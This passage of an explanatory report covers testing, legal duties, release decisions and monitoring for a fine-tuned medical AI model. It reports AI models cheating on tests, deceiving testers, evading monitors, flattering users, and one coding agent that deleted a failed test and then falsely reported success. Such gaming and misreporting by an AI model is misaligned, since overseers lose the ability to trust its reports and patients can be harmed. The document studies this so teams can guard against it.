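The evidence suggests that developers have made progress against recognisable cheating, but it gives little reason for confidence about behaviour that tests don't score. It is also least informative about the models that most fine-tuning teams can use. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, and a low rate in a starting model can rise again during fine-tuning.

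### What fine-tuning services check

OpenAI and Microsoft test a fine-tuned model before a customer can deploy it. OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation describes checks in more than a dozen categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit activity. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft describes a similar check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm.

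These checks can catch a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but they aren't meant to find wrong doses or a habit of agreeing with patients. Passing them is therefore only weak evidence that a medical model is ready for release.

Some checks continue while customers use a model. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk and warns an organisation that repeatedly exceeds the high-risk thresholds. If the organisation keeps exceeding them, usually for seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also delay an answer for further checks or block an individual user. These measures are meant to catch misuse, so they won't detect when the model falsely reassures a patient. A medical service should also decide what a patient will see if OpenAI blocks a request during an emergency.

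### Legal duties when a model changes

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, unless the provider planned and documented it in the original assessment. If another organisation makes such a modification, it takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that fine-tunes a system it bought could become responsible for it.

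These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety approval under EU law. The original Act included medical devices in this group, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating them mainly under medical-device law. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules.

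In the United States, the law generally requires a manufacturer to get new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can avoid a new application for each update by getting approval for a predetermined change control plan. Non-binding FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. A fine-tuning run that fits the plan and passes its tests can then go ahead without another application.

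Both systems favour a team that has written down its hazards, tests and limits before training.

### Deciding what to do with the model

The results should lead to one of four decisions.

| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Release | The upper confidence limit for every hazard is within its limit; specialists have read the new failures; monitoring is ready |
| Restrict | The model is safe in some uses, and the system can reliably keep it out of the others |
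| Retrain | The model exceeds a limit, and the team knows why and can repair the cause |
| Reject | A serious failure has no known cause, the model deceives its testers, or repairs keep failing |

Each restriction needs its own test. If the assistant may not give doses for infants, the team has to check that it recognises questions about infants even when a parent mentions only the child's weight. If a clinician must approve every answer, the test should cover the clinician and the model together, since a busy clinician may approve a mistake that is stated confidently.

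Repeatedly retraining and retesting a model makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. Suppose a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. If five successive versions all have that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 percent. Using new test cases for each version prevents it from fitting the old ones, but it could still pass by chance. The team should limit the number of attempts in advance or require more failure-free trials with each attempt.

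### Monitoring after release

A gradual release limits the harm from failures the tests missed. The assistant might first serve 100 patients a day with a clinician checking every answer, then 1,000 with a clinician checking only the riskier answers. The team should move to the next stage only after a set number of conversations without a serious failure.

Random review becomes less useful as the service grows. If the model gives fatal advice once in 10,000 conversations and clinicians read 200 at random each day, they will find one case every 50 days on average. With 5,000 conversations a day, about 25 patients will receive such advice in that time. Reviewers should therefore prioritize conversations about emergencies and drug doses, and the team should follow up on what happened to the patients.

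The model's own reports are no substitute for checking outcomes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2 percent of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitors about as often. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

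The team should run the release test again whenever it changes the model, the prior prompt or the tools. It should also keep the previous version ready to run and practise switching back to it. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o after deciding to, and in that time the medical service in this example would hold another 5,000 conversations.
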